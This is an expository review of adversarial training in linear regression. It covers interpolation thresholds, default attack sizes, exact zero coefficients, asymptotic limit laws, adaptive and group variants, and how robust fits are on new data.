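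With several observations, the exact fit competes with fits that miss some responses slightly in exchange for a smaller norm. At an exact fit the loss is δ²‖β‖\*², so the best exact fit is the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest ‖β‖\*. Suppose we let the model miss observation i by a small amount r, and the smallest possible norm then falls by αᵢr. The miss adds 2δ‖β‖\*·r/n to the loss through the middle term and saves 2δ²‖β‖\*·αᵢr through the last one. It pays only if δαᵢ exceeds 1/n. Considering misses in either direction, the exact fit is optimal if and only if

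δ ≤ 1/(n · max|αᵢ|).

Ribeiro and colleagues prove this threshold, assuming that no row of X is a linear combination of the others. The αᵢ solve a separate convex problem, maximising αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

For the lasso and ridge regression, a residual of r adds only r²/n to the squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion to r. A small enough residual therefore always lowers the total, so these methods approach the exact fit as λ goes to zero but do not reach it at any positive λ. The formula for λ also fails below the threshold, because its derivation assumed that every residual is nonzero. It would give 2δ²‖β‖₁ there, although no positive λ matches an exact fit.

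The threshold depends on n, as an example with two observations shows. Suppose the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both responses are 1. The only exact fit is β = (1, 1). Under per-feature limits its attacked loss is (2δ)², while zero coefficients have a loss of 1. The exact fit is therefore best only up to δ = 0.5, half the threshold for one such observation. The threshold falls because fitting the second observation exactly requires a second nonzero coefficient, and each coefficient strengthens the attack on both predictions.

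This example contradicts the 2022 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, which stated that an exact fit is optimal whenever δ is below the smallest non-zero absolute entry of X. That entry is 1 here, but at δ = 0.6 the exact fit has a loss of 1.44, and setting all coefficients to zero gives a lower loss. (Adding a third feature that is always zero gives more features than observations and changes nothing else.) The 2023 threshold gives the correct value of 0.5.

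Ribeiro and colleagues also use the singular values of X to derive limits on the threshold. These limits avoid the separate problem but are very loose. For 60 observations of 200 independent standard normal features, the upper limit for per-feature attacks is roughly 700 times the lower one.

A simulation with data of this kind used 60 observations, 200 features and noise of standard deviation 1, and was repeated five times. The training errors of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually as the penalty weight λ decreased, but the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero when the attack size δ fell below the computed threshold. The same happened with features that were noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, with random nonlinear transformations of the diabetes measurements, and with wheat genomes.

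The 2022 paper also held δ fixed and added features to a simulation with 100 observations, and the training error again dropped suddenly. Extra features offer cheaper ways to fit each observation, so the threshold tends to rise until it passes the fixed δ. (Whether such exact fits are robust on new data is a separate question.)

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* adds that if several vectors α solve the separate problem, the threshold uses the one whose largest absolute entry is smallest. It also shows that the square-root lasso fits the data exactly below a positive threshold, which is at least as high as the one for adversarial training. The ordinary lasso has no such threshold because the mean squared residual, unlike its square root, has no kink where all residuals are zero.

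### Why the noise level is not needed

To outweigh the noise, the lasso's λ must exceed a multiple of ‖Xᵀε‖∞/n, where ε is the vector of noise values. This threshold grows in proportion to the noise.

Adversarial training makes most of this adjustment automatically. For small attacks, the effective λ is roughly 2δ·mean|e|, which grows with the noise because the residuals do. In the small data set, with δ fixed at 0.1, doubling the residuals raised the effective λ by a factor of 1.85.

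Ribeiro and colleagues make this precise by proving bounds on the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the true regression function at the training inputs. This error excludes the noise in the responses.

| Method | Condition | Bound on the prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | λ > 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/n | 8λ‖β⁰‖₁ |
| Adversarial training, per-feature limits | δ > 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ | 8δ‖β⁰‖₁(mean\|ε\| + 10δ‖β⁰‖₁) |

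Multiplying all the noise by ten makes the lasso's condition ten times stricter. The factor cancels in the condition for δ because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If we set λ = δ·mean|ε|, the two conditions become the same, and the bounds differ only by the term 80δ²‖β⁰‖₁². That term is small when δ‖β⁰‖₁ is far below the size of the noise.

The 2026 paper on distributionally robust regression tightens the result. It requires only δ > 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ and bounds the error by

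6δ‖β⁰‖₁·mean|ε| + 2δ²‖β⁰‖₁².

The proof starts from the fact that the fitted coefficients β̂ have an attacked loss no larger than that of β⁰. Writing out both losses and rearranging shows that the prediction error is at most

2εᵀX(β̂ − β⁰)/n + 2δ‖β⁰‖₁·mean|ε| + δ²‖β⁰‖₁².

The first term measures how much the model has fitted the noise. It is at most 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/n times the sum of ‖β̂‖₁ and ‖β⁰‖₁, and the condition on δ makes this less than δ·mean|ε| times the same sum. A separate lemma shows that ‖β̂‖₁ is at most (3 + δ‖β⁰‖₁/mean|ε|)‖β⁰‖₁. Substituting this for ‖β̂‖₁ gives the bound.

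To turn the condition into a rule for δ, suppose that the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and that no entry of X exceeds M in absolute value. Each entry of Xᵀε/n is then normal with a standard deviation of at most Mσ/√n, and the largest of p such entries is typically at most about √(2 log p) times that. The average absolute noise is close to 0.8σ. Dividing one by the other removes σ, which leaves

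δ proportional to M√(log p/n).

The corresponding rule for the lasso is λ proportional to Mσ√(log p/n). With these choices, the prediction error of both methods shrinks at least as fast as √(log p/n). The 2026 paper proves that the rule for δ works for every method between the square-root lasso and adversarial training.

Under stronger assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. These assumptions are that the true model is sparse and that the features satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out certain combinations of features that nearly cancel. In the 2026 paper's simulations, the error fell at this faster rate with ten independent features, five of them relevant, and at the slower rate with two features whose correlation broke the condition. Four methods from the family, including those at both ends of it, behaved alike.

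Under this rule, the appropriate δ still depends on the shape of the noise, though not on its scale. Laplace noise has heavier tails than normal noise, and its average absolute value is 0.71σ, compared with 0.80σ for normal noise. In a large sample, this makes the ratio ‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ about 13% larger, so δ should be larger by the same factor.

The automatic adjustment also relies on residuals that resemble the noise. A model with many features can make its residuals much smaller than the noise, which lowers the effective penalty and lets the residuals shrink further. If δ is below the interpolation threshold, the model ends up fitting the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, for normal noise and a large enough sample, the δ required by their error bound is above that threshold. An interpolator reproduces all the noise, so its prediction error at the training inputs is about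 σ² and cannot satisfy a bound that shrinks towards zero.

### A default attack size

The noise ε is unknown, but its scale doesn't matter, so we can replace it with simulated noise. In their 2024 paper on algorithms, Ribeiro and colleagues draw many vectors of standard normal noise, compute ‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ for each, and use the 95th percentile as the default δ. This requires the features but not the responses. (One formula in the appendix omits the subscript in ‖ε‖₁, but the main text includes it.)

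If the response is normal noise unrelated to any feature, its all-zero threshold is the same ratio that the default δ is based on. Adversarial training with the default δ therefore sets every coefficient to zero in 95% of such data sets.

For 500 observations of 1,000 uncorrelated features with values 1 and −1, the default δ is about 0.23, but the constants in the 2026 paper would require δ to be above 0.53 for a 95% guarantee. Such a guarantee has to cover unfavourable cases, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that omitting the factor of 3 in their theorem worked better in practice. In their 2023 paper, they had multiplied the ratio for a single random noise vector by 0.5 after seeing that 3 was too cautious.

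In the small data set, the default attack size is 1, which is also the size that removes both coefficients. The signs of four random noise values match one of the two features, or its negative, a quarter of the time, and the ratio is then exactly 1. Four observations are too few to distinguish even a strong relationship from chance by this standard.

The 2024 paper compared the default δ with a lasso whose λ came from cross-validation, which tries many values and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. The hardest test was to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic markers. Adversarial training with the default δ reached an R² of 0.35, and the cross-validated lasso reached 0.38. The middle half of the bootstrap results ran from 0.27 to 0.46 for adversarial training and from 0.27 to 0.41 for the lasso. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the test does not show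 which method predicts better.

| Data set | Observations | Features | R², default δ | R², cross-validated lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat genomes | 504 | 55,067 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Pollution and mortality | 60 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 127 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
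| House sales | 21,613 | about 20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Diamond prices | about 54,000 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The default never beat the cross-validated lasso, but it was at most 0.05 behind and needed only one fit. A small loss is expected because a δ that excludes nearly all chance correlations also shrinks useful coefficients. Cross-validation chooses the penalty only for prediction and, as the paper notes, often keeps too many variables.

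The large data sets are a poor test of how to choose δ. With thousands of observations and about ten features, the model needs hardly any penalty, and ridge regression with its software's default weight did about as well as adversarial training. On the pollution data, where a penalty matters more, default ridge regression scored 0.61, compared with 0.71 for Euclidean adversarial training with its own default δ.

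The lasso with its software's default weight had an R² of about zero on all seven smaller problems (the comparison did not include the wheat data). That weight equals λ = 2 in the scaling used here. If the features and the response are standardised, as the reported errors suggest, the lasso sets every coefficient to zero once λ reaches twice the largest absolute correlation between a feature and the response. This threshold cannot exceed 2, so the default removes every feature from any data set standardised this way. A smaller fixed λ would avoid this, but the right value would still depend on the noise.

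*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the idea to kernel regression, which fits nonlinear functions. Its default δ is proportional to 1/√n, and the method matched or beat cross-validated kernel ridge regression on the benchmarks tested, though it still used cross-validation to choose the kernel parameter. The paper recommends this shrinking δ for predictions on clean data. For a model that will face real attacks, it suggests a fixed δ proportional to the size of the expected attack, since attacks do not get weaker as the training set grows.

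## When coefficients become exactly zero

In the small data set, a per-feature attack makes the second feature's coefficient zero at δ = 0.2. Under Euclidean attacks, both coefficients stay nonzero until δ reaches about 1.01, where both become zero. Ribeiro and colleagues showed in 2022 that per-feature attacks give sparse solutions in linear regression. Whether the zeros fall on the right features depends on how fast δ shrinks as the data set grows.

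### Flat sides and round edges

A model with coefficients (2.2, 0) ignores x₂, so its lines of equal prediction are vertical. The attacker can raise the prediction by at most 2.2δ, and every point on the right side of the attacker's square gives this increase.

If x₂ now has a coefficient of 0.01, the line tilts slightly, and the last point it touches is a corner. There the attacker moves x₂ by the full δ, and the prediction shifts by 2.21δ. On a disc, the same tilt barely moves the point of contact, and the shift grows only from 2.2δ to 2.20002δ.

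In general, a small coefficient t on the second feature adds δ|t| to the shift under a per-feature limit, but only about δt²/(2|β₁|) under a Euclidean limit. Using the feature also lowers the mean squared error by an amount proportional to t when t is small. Under a Euclidean limit, this reduction therefore outweighs the harm from the added shift for small enough t, unless the feature is completely unrelated to the residuals. Under a per-feature limit, the harm is also proportional to t, so the best coefficient is exactly zero if the harm per unit of t exceeds the reduction per unit.

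For coefficients to become exactly zero, the flat sides of the region of permitted changes have to face along the feature axes. Suppose instead that the attacker may change the features by a total of δ across all features. With two features, the region is then a square standing on one corner. The best attack puts the whole change into the feature with the largest coefficient, so a small coefficient on another feature does not add to the damage.

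| Limit on the attacker at δ = 0.3 | Region | Trained coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature moves by at most 0.3 | Square | (2.202, 0) |
| Euclidean distance at most 0.3 | Disc | (2.209, 0.368) |
| Sum of all changes at most 0.3 | Square on one corner | (2.202, 0.5) |

The optimality condition from the previous section gives an exact test for a zero. Write aᵢ = eᵢ + δ‖β‖₁sᵢ for the residual of observation i after the attack. Under per-feature limits, feature j has a coefficient of zero if

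|mean of xᵢⱼaᵢ| ≤ δ · mean|aᵢ|.

The right-hand side is the most an attacker could change the mean of xᵢⱼaᵢ by moving each entry of column j by at most δ. A feature therefore drops out if changes of that size could make it unrelated to the attacked residuals. For x₂ at δ = 0.3, the two sides are 0.5 and 0.798, half the rates of 1 and 1.596 found earlier. Under Euclidean limits, a single coefficient can be zero while others are nonzero only if the mean of xᵢⱼaᵢ is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data.

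*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* treats the methods between the square-root lasso and adversarial training as one family. All of these methods can set coefficients to exactly zero when the perturbation limits are per feature. Apart from the residuals, their losses then depend on the coefficients only through ‖β‖₁, which has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero.

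### What the attack does in a large sample

As n grows, the least-squares coefficient of an irrelevant feature approaches zero but almost never equals it. If the feature has mean square one and is uncorrelated with the others, the coefficient's typical size is σ/√n. To remove such features without badly distorting the relevant coefficients, the attack's effect must be about the same size, so δ shrinks as n grows in large-sample theory. The natural starting point is δ = η/√n, where η is a constant.

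In 2018, Zuo derived the limiting behaviour of a broader class of attacks called generalised FGSM. In ordinary FGSM, the perturbation depends on the coefficients only through their signs, while the generalised version allows other rules, which correspond to other penalties. If a rule shifts each prediction by δP(β) instead of δ‖β‖₁, the attacked loss is the mean of (|e| + δP(β))², whose leading attack term is 2δP(β)·mean|e|. Near the true coefficients, mean|e| approaches E|ε|, the average absolute noise, so in a large sample the attack acts like the penalty P multiplied by E|ε|.

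For the ordinary per-feature attack, Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove a limit law that covers linear, logistic and other generalised linear models. The number of features stays fixed while n grows. In linear regression with noise independent of the features, write β⁰ for the true coefficients, β̂ for the trained ones and H for the limit of XᵀX/n. With δ = η/√n, the scaled error √n(β̂ − β⁰) then behaves like the vector u that minimises

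½uᵀHu − Gᵀu + η·E|ε|·(Σ uⱼ sign(βⱼ⁰) + Σ |uⱼ|).

The first sum runs over the relevant features and the second over the irrelevant ones. G is a normal random vector with mean zero and covariance σ²H. Without the attack terms, the minimiser is H⁻¹G, the usual random error of least squares. The attack pulls every coefficient towards zero with the same strength, but only the terms for irrelevant features have a kink at u = 0, which can keep their coefficients at exactly zero.

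With uncorrelated features of mean square one, the law splits into a formula for each coefficient:

relevant: √n(β̂ⱼ − βⱼ⁰) → Gⱼ − η·E|ε|·sign(βⱼ⁰)

irrelevant: √n β̂ⱼ → sign(Gⱼ) · max(|Gⱼ| − η·E|ε|, 0)

A relevant coefficient has its usual random error plus a fixed shift towards zero. An irrelevant coefficient is zero if its random error is smaller than that shift. For normal noise, E|ε| is about 0.8σ, so the probability of a zero does not depend on σ. The table gives the limiting values for a model with seven irrelevant features.

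| η | A given irrelevant coefficient is zero | All seven are zero | Shift of relevant coefficients, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 2% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 89% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 2.4 |

Under a Euclidean attack of the same size, the limiting distribution is normal, with no point mass at zero. If the features are uncorrelated, the coefficient of an irrelevant feature behaves as it does under least squares.

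### Unbalanced signs and a missing term

The law above assumes that the signs of the noise are balanced. Otherwise the expression to minimise contains one more term,

−η‖β⁰‖₁ · E[sign(ε)x]ᵀu,

which pushes coefficients in the direction that helps to predict the signs. Zuo calls data without this problem "sign neutral" and shows that the additional bias has no counterpart in ordinary penalised estimation. Independent noise and centred features guarantee that the term vanishes. If the noise depends on the features, it can average zero everywhere and still have unbalanced signs.

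An extreme case shows how much harm this can do. Suppose an irrelevant feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is exponential with its mean subtracted, so that most values are small and negative and a few are large and positive. When the feature is −1, the sign of the noise is flipped. The least-squares coefficient of this feature still approaches zero. But E[sign(ε)x] is −0.26 and E|ε| is 0.74, so if the true coefficients have ‖β⁰‖₁ above 2.8, the attack pushes this coefficient away from zero more strongly than it pulls it back. The probability that the estimated coefficient is exactly zero then rises with η at first, but falls towards zero as η grows further.

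Zuo also proves that generalised FGSM has a weak form of the oracle property. An estimator has the full property if it identifies the relevant features and estimates their coefficients as well as if those features were known in advance. The theorem has a gap in the ℓ₁ case because its first-order condition for the non-zero coefficients omits the shrinkage term −η·E|ε|·sign(βⱼ⁰), which the limit law in the same paper includes.

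The omission matters because the shift does not shrink relative to the random error as the sample grows. With 10,000 observations, σ = 2 and η = 1, a relevant coefficient has a standard error of 0.020 and a shift of 0.016. With a hundred times as much data, both are a tenth as large. The missing term also affects irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones, because their coefficients move to make up for the shrinkage. The condition without the term would be right for penalties that have a kink at zero but level off for large coefficients, and so do not shrink them.

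### Faster and slower rates

Xie and Huo study attack sizes of the form δ = η/n^γ, where a larger γ means that the attack fades faster.

- If γ is above 1/2, the attack has no effect in the limit. The trained coefficients have the same distribution as those from least squares, and true zeros are not estimated as zero.
- If γ equals 1/2, the limit law above applies, and true zeros come out as exactly zero with positive probability.
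- If γ is below 1/2, the error shrinks at the slower rate n^(−γ). At that scale the random part disappears, and only the shift caused by the attack is left.

They conclude that γ = 1/2 is the only choice that recovers sparsity. Even then, the probability of selecting the wrong support does not fall to zero as the sample grows. The random error of an irrelevant coefficient and the threshold that removes it both shrink like 1/√n, so more data does not make the error smaller relative to the threshold. In the table, the limiting probability of selecting the right support is 2% at η = 1. A larger η raises this probability, but never to 100%.

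Xie and Huo's claim that the support stays wrong for every γ is too strong when γ is below 1/2. They argue that the limit is then non-random and so has no chance of being zero, but a non-random limit can be zero. Their formula gives exactly zero for every irrelevant feature if the features are uncorrelated and the signs are balanced.

The test for a zero coefficient confirms this. For independent, normally distributed features, the mean of xᵢⱼaᵢ is typically of order 1/√n, while the threshold δ·mean|aᵢ| shrinks more slowly, as n^(−γ). The threshold eventually exceeds all the chance correlations, and adversarial training then selects exactly the relevant features with probability approaching one.

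Correlation between features can keep an irrelevant feature's coefficient from becoming exactly zero. Suppose two uncorrelated relevant features have positive coefficients, and an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Shrinking the two relevant coefficients leaves part of their combined effect in the residuals. The irrelevant feature's covariance with the residuals is then 1.2 times the threshold the attack sets for entering the model, so the feature enters however large the sample. With correlations of 0.4, the covariance is 0.8 times the threshold, and the feature stays out. The mutual incoherence condition of Maurya and Honorio rules out cases like the first.

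A slower rate also makes the estimates less accurate. With uncorrelated features, the threshold for removing an irrelevant coefficient and the amount subtracted from a relevant one are the same number, about δ·E|ε|. This number has to be well above σ/√n to get the support right but well below it to leave the relevant coefficients nearly unbiased, so no choice of δ can do both. At γ = 1/3 and η = 1, each relevant coefficient already shrinks by 2.5 standard errors with 1,000 observations.

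### Adaptive adversarial training

Xie and Huo's remedy is to give each feature its own limit, in two steps. The first step fits the model without an attack, which gives coefficients bⱼ. The second step is adversarial training in which feature j may move by up to δ/|bⱼ|. A feature with a small initial coefficient may therefore move a long way, and the loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + δ Σⱼ |βⱼ|/|bⱼ|)².

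The adaptive lasso, an older method, puts the same weights on the coefficients in the lasso penalty.

In the small data set, the initial coefficients are 3 and 0.5, so x₂ may move six times as far as x₁. The second coefficient reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.118, when the limits are 0.04 for x₁ and 0.24 for x₂, and the first coefficient is still 2.92. Under plain adversarial training, the first coefficient shrinks to 2.5 before the second reaches zero.

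With the weights, the threshold below which a coefficient becomes zero differs from the amount by which larger coefficients shrink. For uncorrelated features and a small δ, the adaptive method subtracts about δ·E|ε|/|b| from a coefficient b, and returns zero if this amount exceeds |b|, or equivalently if b² < δ·E|ε|. The threshold for |b| is therefore √(δ·E|ε|), which is much larger than δ·E|ε| when δ is small. As n grows, δ must shrink more slowly than 1/n for the threshold to exceed the chance coefficients, but faster than 1/√n to leave the relevant coefficients nearly unbiased. Both conditions hold if δ is proportional to n^(−γ) with γ between 1/2 and 1.

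Xie and Huo prove that the adaptive method selects the right support with probability approaching one for every γ between 0 and 1. For γ above 1/2, the estimates of the relevant coefficients also have the same distribution as least squares estimates computed with the support known. With independent standard normal features, their total variance is then proportional to the number of relevant features instead of the number of all features. At γ = 1/2, the estimate of each relevant coefficient keeps a shift that, when scaled by √n, is η·E|ε|/|βⱼ⁰|, so the shift is larger for smaller coefficients.

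Under the new limits, feature j may move by an amount that changes the initial model's prediction by at most δ, so δ now has the units of the response. Rescaling a column changes its coefficient and its limit to match, so the method no longer depends on the features' units. But the adaptive method's δ must be adjusted for the noise level, unlike the plain method's. The threshold √(δ·E|ε|) has to exceed a multiple of σ/√n, and the smallest δ that achieves this is proportional to σ.

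### How the two methods compare in simulations

Xie and Huo simulated ten independent standard normal features. Three had coefficients of 1, 0.8 and −0.4, and the other seven were irrelevant. All attacks used η = 1. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the estimated and the true coefficients.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 600 | n = 800 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
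| Plain, γ = 1/3 | 0.5665 | 0.5218 | 0.4597 | 0.3087 | 0.2645 | 0.2424 |
| Plain, γ = 1/2 | 0.2411 | 0.1607 | 0.0996 | 0.0606 | 0.0525 | 0.0497 |
| Plain, γ = 1 | 0.0895 | 0.0816 | 0.0739 | 0.0564 | 0.0466 | 0.0304 |
| Adaptive, γ = 2/3 | 0.1612 | 0.1123 | 0.0587 | 0.0254 | 0.0234 | 0.0254 |

Plain training with γ = 1 was the most accurate method with 100 or 200 observations, and the adaptive method was the most accurate with 400 or more. At every sample size, the adaptive method was more accurate than plain training with γ = 1/2, the rate meant for finding zero coefficients. Plain training with γ = 1 is nearly the same as least squares, and it did not shrink the irrelevant coefficients.

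The adaptive method's late start fits the theory. At γ = 2/3, the ratio of its shrinkage to the random error falls only as n^(−1/6). Going from 100 to 1,000 observations reduces the ratio by about a third, and reducing it to a tenth of its value at n = 100 would take 100 million observations.

The errors reported for γ = 1 are roughly three to five times what the stated noise variance of 0.01 would produce, so the actual noise may have been larger than that. At a variance of 0.01, least squares would have an error of about 0.03 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 1,000. Each reported error also comes from a single run on the first n observations of the generated data. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but the slight rise in the adaptive method's error between 800 and 1,000 observations is weak evidence of a real increase.

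The same pattern appeared when they predicted house prices in California from eight features. With 100 training observations, the adaptive method had a mean squared error of 0.638 on test data, while the three plain versions had errors between 0.355 and 0.380. Plain training with γ = 1 was still slightly ahead at 300 observations. From 600 onwards the adaptive method was best, but by less than 0.006. A poor fit in the method's first step probably explains the bad result at n = 100, since it sets the limits for the wrong features.

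In a logistic regression with true coefficients of 0.3, 0.1 and eight zeros, plain adversarial training with the strongest attack (γ = 1/3) had the smallest error at n = 1,000. Its error was 0.122, compared with 0.181 for the adaptive method. Heavy shrinkage does little harm when almost all coefficients are close to zero. The adaptive method had the smallest error at all five larger sample sizes, from 2,000 to 10,000.

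### More features than observations

The two-step method needs initial coefficients that approach the true ones, and least squares cannot provide them when there are more features than observations. Xie and Huo leave open whether the method still works when the number of features grows with n. A result for plain adversarial training covers this setting, but it concerns prediction accuracy and does not guarantee the right support.

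Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, bound the model's prediction error at the training inputs. If s of the p features are relevant and δ is proportional to √(log p/n), this error is of order

s · log p / n.

Doubling the sample size halves the bound, while going from 500 to 1,000 features raises it by only 11%. No method can achieve a better rate over all models with s relevant features, except by a logarithmic factor. Ribeiro and colleagues had proved the slower rate of 1/√n without assuming that the model is sparse.

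The faster rate requires the restricted eigenvalue condition, which stops certain combinations of features from nearly cancelling. Let v be the difference between two coefficient vectors. If the absolute entries of v outside some set of s features add up to at most three times those inside it, then

‖Xv‖₂/√n ≥ κ‖v‖₂ for some κ > 0.

To see how this speeds up the rate, let v be the error β̂ − β⁰ and let D² = ‖Xv‖₂²/n be the prediction error. When δ is large enough to outweigh the noise, D² is at most a constant times δ·mean|ε|·‖v‖₁. This alone gives the slow rate. But the attack also keeps most of the error on the s relevant features, so that ‖v‖₁ ≤ 4√s‖v‖₂, and the condition bounds ‖v‖₂ by D/κ. Substituting both gives

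D² ≤ constant · δ · mean|ε| · √s · D/κ.

Dividing by D and squaring leaves a bound proportional to sδ², which is of order s·log p/n.

This outline ignores the attack term δ²‖β‖₁², and the theorem has to allow for it. For δ ≥ 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁, the full bound is

½D² ≤ 3sδ² · max{9(mean|ε|)²/κ², 164‖β⁰‖₂²}.

The second entry in the maximum does not depend on the noise, so this bound does not shrink with the noise as the corresponding bound for the lasso does. The optimality therefore concerns s, p and n, with the noise and the size of the coefficients held within fixed limits.

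The constants are also far too large for practical use. The paper tests the theory on 500 features. The first four have coefficients between 0.1 and 0.25, the last four have coefficients between 0.9 and 1.05, and the rest have coefficients of zero. At n = 400, the bound on D² is about 31,000, whereas a model that predicts zero for every observation has an error of about 4. The prescribed attack size is about 5.5√(log p/n), which is 0.68 at n = 400. If the features are independent standard normal variables, an attack of about 0.66 is enough to set every coefficient to zero.

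The simulation used attack sizes proportional to 1/√n, evidently with a smaller constant. Over sample sizes from 50 to 400, with five runs at each, a log-log plot of the error against n had a slope of about −1. This supports the predicted rate, at least for the one set of coefficients tested and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### Removing whole groups of features

A modeller may want to keep or drop a whole group of related features, such as the yes-or-no columns that encode one categorical variable, or genes in the same pathway. Xie and Huo achieve this by separately limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation within each group.

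With three features, the first two of which form a group, the permitted region is a cylinder. Its round wall treats the first two features like a Euclidean attack, so neither of their coefficients becomes zero without the other. Its flat ends treat the third feature like a per-feature attack. The dual norm is

√(β₁² + β₂²) + |β₃|,

which is the penalty of the group lasso. In general it is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, with weights if the groups have different limits.

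Suppose that L groups cover all the features, and that g of them contain every relevant feature. If these g groups have m features in total, the prediction error is of order

(m + g · log L)/n.

The result needs a group version of the restricted eigenvalue condition and assumes that the features within each group are orthogonal with mean square one. The logarithm multiplies the number of relevant groups, rather than the number of relevant features as in s·log p, but irrelevant features inside relevant groups count towards m.

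Xie and Huo's simulation with 500 features was close to ideal for this method, because the eight relevant features exactly filled two of the 125 groups of four. The group version had lower errors than plain adversarial training. In this simulation, m + g·log L is about 18, compared with about 50 for s·log p, although the larger constant in the group bound reduces the guaranteed advantage to about 20%. If the eight relevant features had been spread over eight groups, m + g·log L would have been about 71, and the group bound would have been worse even before allowing for the constants.

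## How robust penalised and adversarially trained fits are on new data

A model that withstands an attack on its training data may do worse on new inputs. Its adversarial risk is the mean squared error it would have on new observations if an attacker moved every input by up to δ in the worst direction. By the attacked-loss formula, this is the average of (|e| + δ‖β‖\*)² over new data, or

adversarial risk = R + 2δ‖β‖\* · mean|e| + δ²‖β‖\*²,

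where R is the ordinary mean squared error on new data. If the residuals are roughly normal, mean|e| is about 0.8√R, and the adversarial risk then depends only on R and the dual norm of the coefficients.

### Which penalty suits which attacker

When two models make the same predictions on clean data, the one whose coefficients have the smaller dual norm is more robust. The dual norm is determined by the norm that limits the attacker's perturbations, so the more robust model can differ from one type of attack to another.

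In one example, 100 independent weak features each have mean zero and variance one, and one strong feature equals their sum divided by 10, so it also has variance one. The response is the strong feature plus normal noise of variance one. A model can give the strong feature a coefficient of 1, give each weak feature a coefficient of 0.1, or mix the two. All these models predict equally well on clean data, with R = 1, but the attacker can change each of the 101 features separately.

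| Coefficients | ‖β‖₁ (per-feature limit) | ‖β‖₂ (Euclidean limit) | Largest coefficient (limit on the sum of changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the strong feature | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 on each weak feature | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 on the strong feature, 0.05 on each weak one | 5.5 | **0.71** | 0.5 |
| 0.091 on all 101 features | 9.2 | 0.91 | **0.091** |

The bold entries are the smallest possible values among models that make these predictions. A lasso penalty favours the first model, a ridge penalty the third, and a penalty on the largest absolute coefficient the fourth.

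With δ = 0.1, a per-feature attack raises the error from 1 to 1.17 for the sparse model in the first row and to 3.60 for the spread-out model in the second. If the attacker may instead change the features by a total of 0.1, the sparse model's error is still 1.17, but the spread-out model's is only 1.02. The sparse model is now more fragile because the attacker can apply the entire change to the only feature it uses. The lasso is therefore a risky choice when a few sensors may be badly corrupted, even though it protects well against small errors in all of them.

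A penalty that doesn't match the attacker still gives some protection. Ridge regression limits the damage from an attacker whose total change across all features is bounded, because the largest absolute coefficient never exceeds ‖β‖₂. It gives only weak protection against an attacker who can change every feature by up to a fixed amount, because that damage depends on ‖β‖₁, which can be as large as √p‖β‖₂.

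### When adding features helps

Ribeiro and Schön studied how adversarial risk changes with the number of features, using the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm (or least squares when there are fewer features than observations). In their simplest model, the features are independent, and both the features and the noise have variance one. The squared length of the true coefficient vector is 2 regardless of the number of features. Random matrix theory gives the ordinary error and the norm of the fitted coefficients in large samples. For normal features, the adversarial risk can then be calculated from these using the formula above. The table uses a strong Euclidean attack with δ = 2.

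| Features per observation | Ordinary error | ‖β‖₂ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 21.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 3.32 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 0.81 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.56 | 7.2 |

The ordinary error and the adversarial risk both peak when there are about as many features as observations, because fitting the noise then takes very large coefficients. Both fall again as the number of features grows, a pattern called double descent. The ordinary error never falls back to its value at 0.5 features per observation, but the adversarial risk drops far below its own value at that ratio. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that extra features can make a model more robust to Euclidean attacks.

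The table also shows that the improvement comes partly from the fitted coefficients shrinking towards zero as the number of features grows and the data determine a smaller share of the true coefficient vector. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 3 with or without an attack, which is lower than every adversarial risk in the table.

### Fitting with one norm and facing another

Extra features do not make the same interpolator more robust to per-feature attacks. It spreads its coefficients over all the features, so ‖β‖₁ is about 0.8√p times ‖β‖₂, close to the largest possible ratio. Since ‖β‖₂ falls like √(n/p), ‖β‖₁ stays roughly constant as p grows.

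For one step of this argument, Ribeiro and Schön rely on a conjecture, supported by simulations, that projecting a vector onto a random n-dimensional subspace gives an average ℓ₁ norm of about 0.8√n times the vector's original ℓ₂ norm. The constant is plausible because, when p is much larger than n, the entries of the projected vector are roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a mean-zero normal variable is about 0.8 standard deviations.

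Whether extra features do harm depends on how the features are scaled, as in the earlier example where many noisy features each carry part of the response. If each feature shrinks like 1/√p, the Euclidean length of the input stays constant and ‖β‖₁ grows like √p. If each shrinks like 1/√(log p), the largest entry of the input stays roughly constant and ‖β‖₁ grows only like √(log p).

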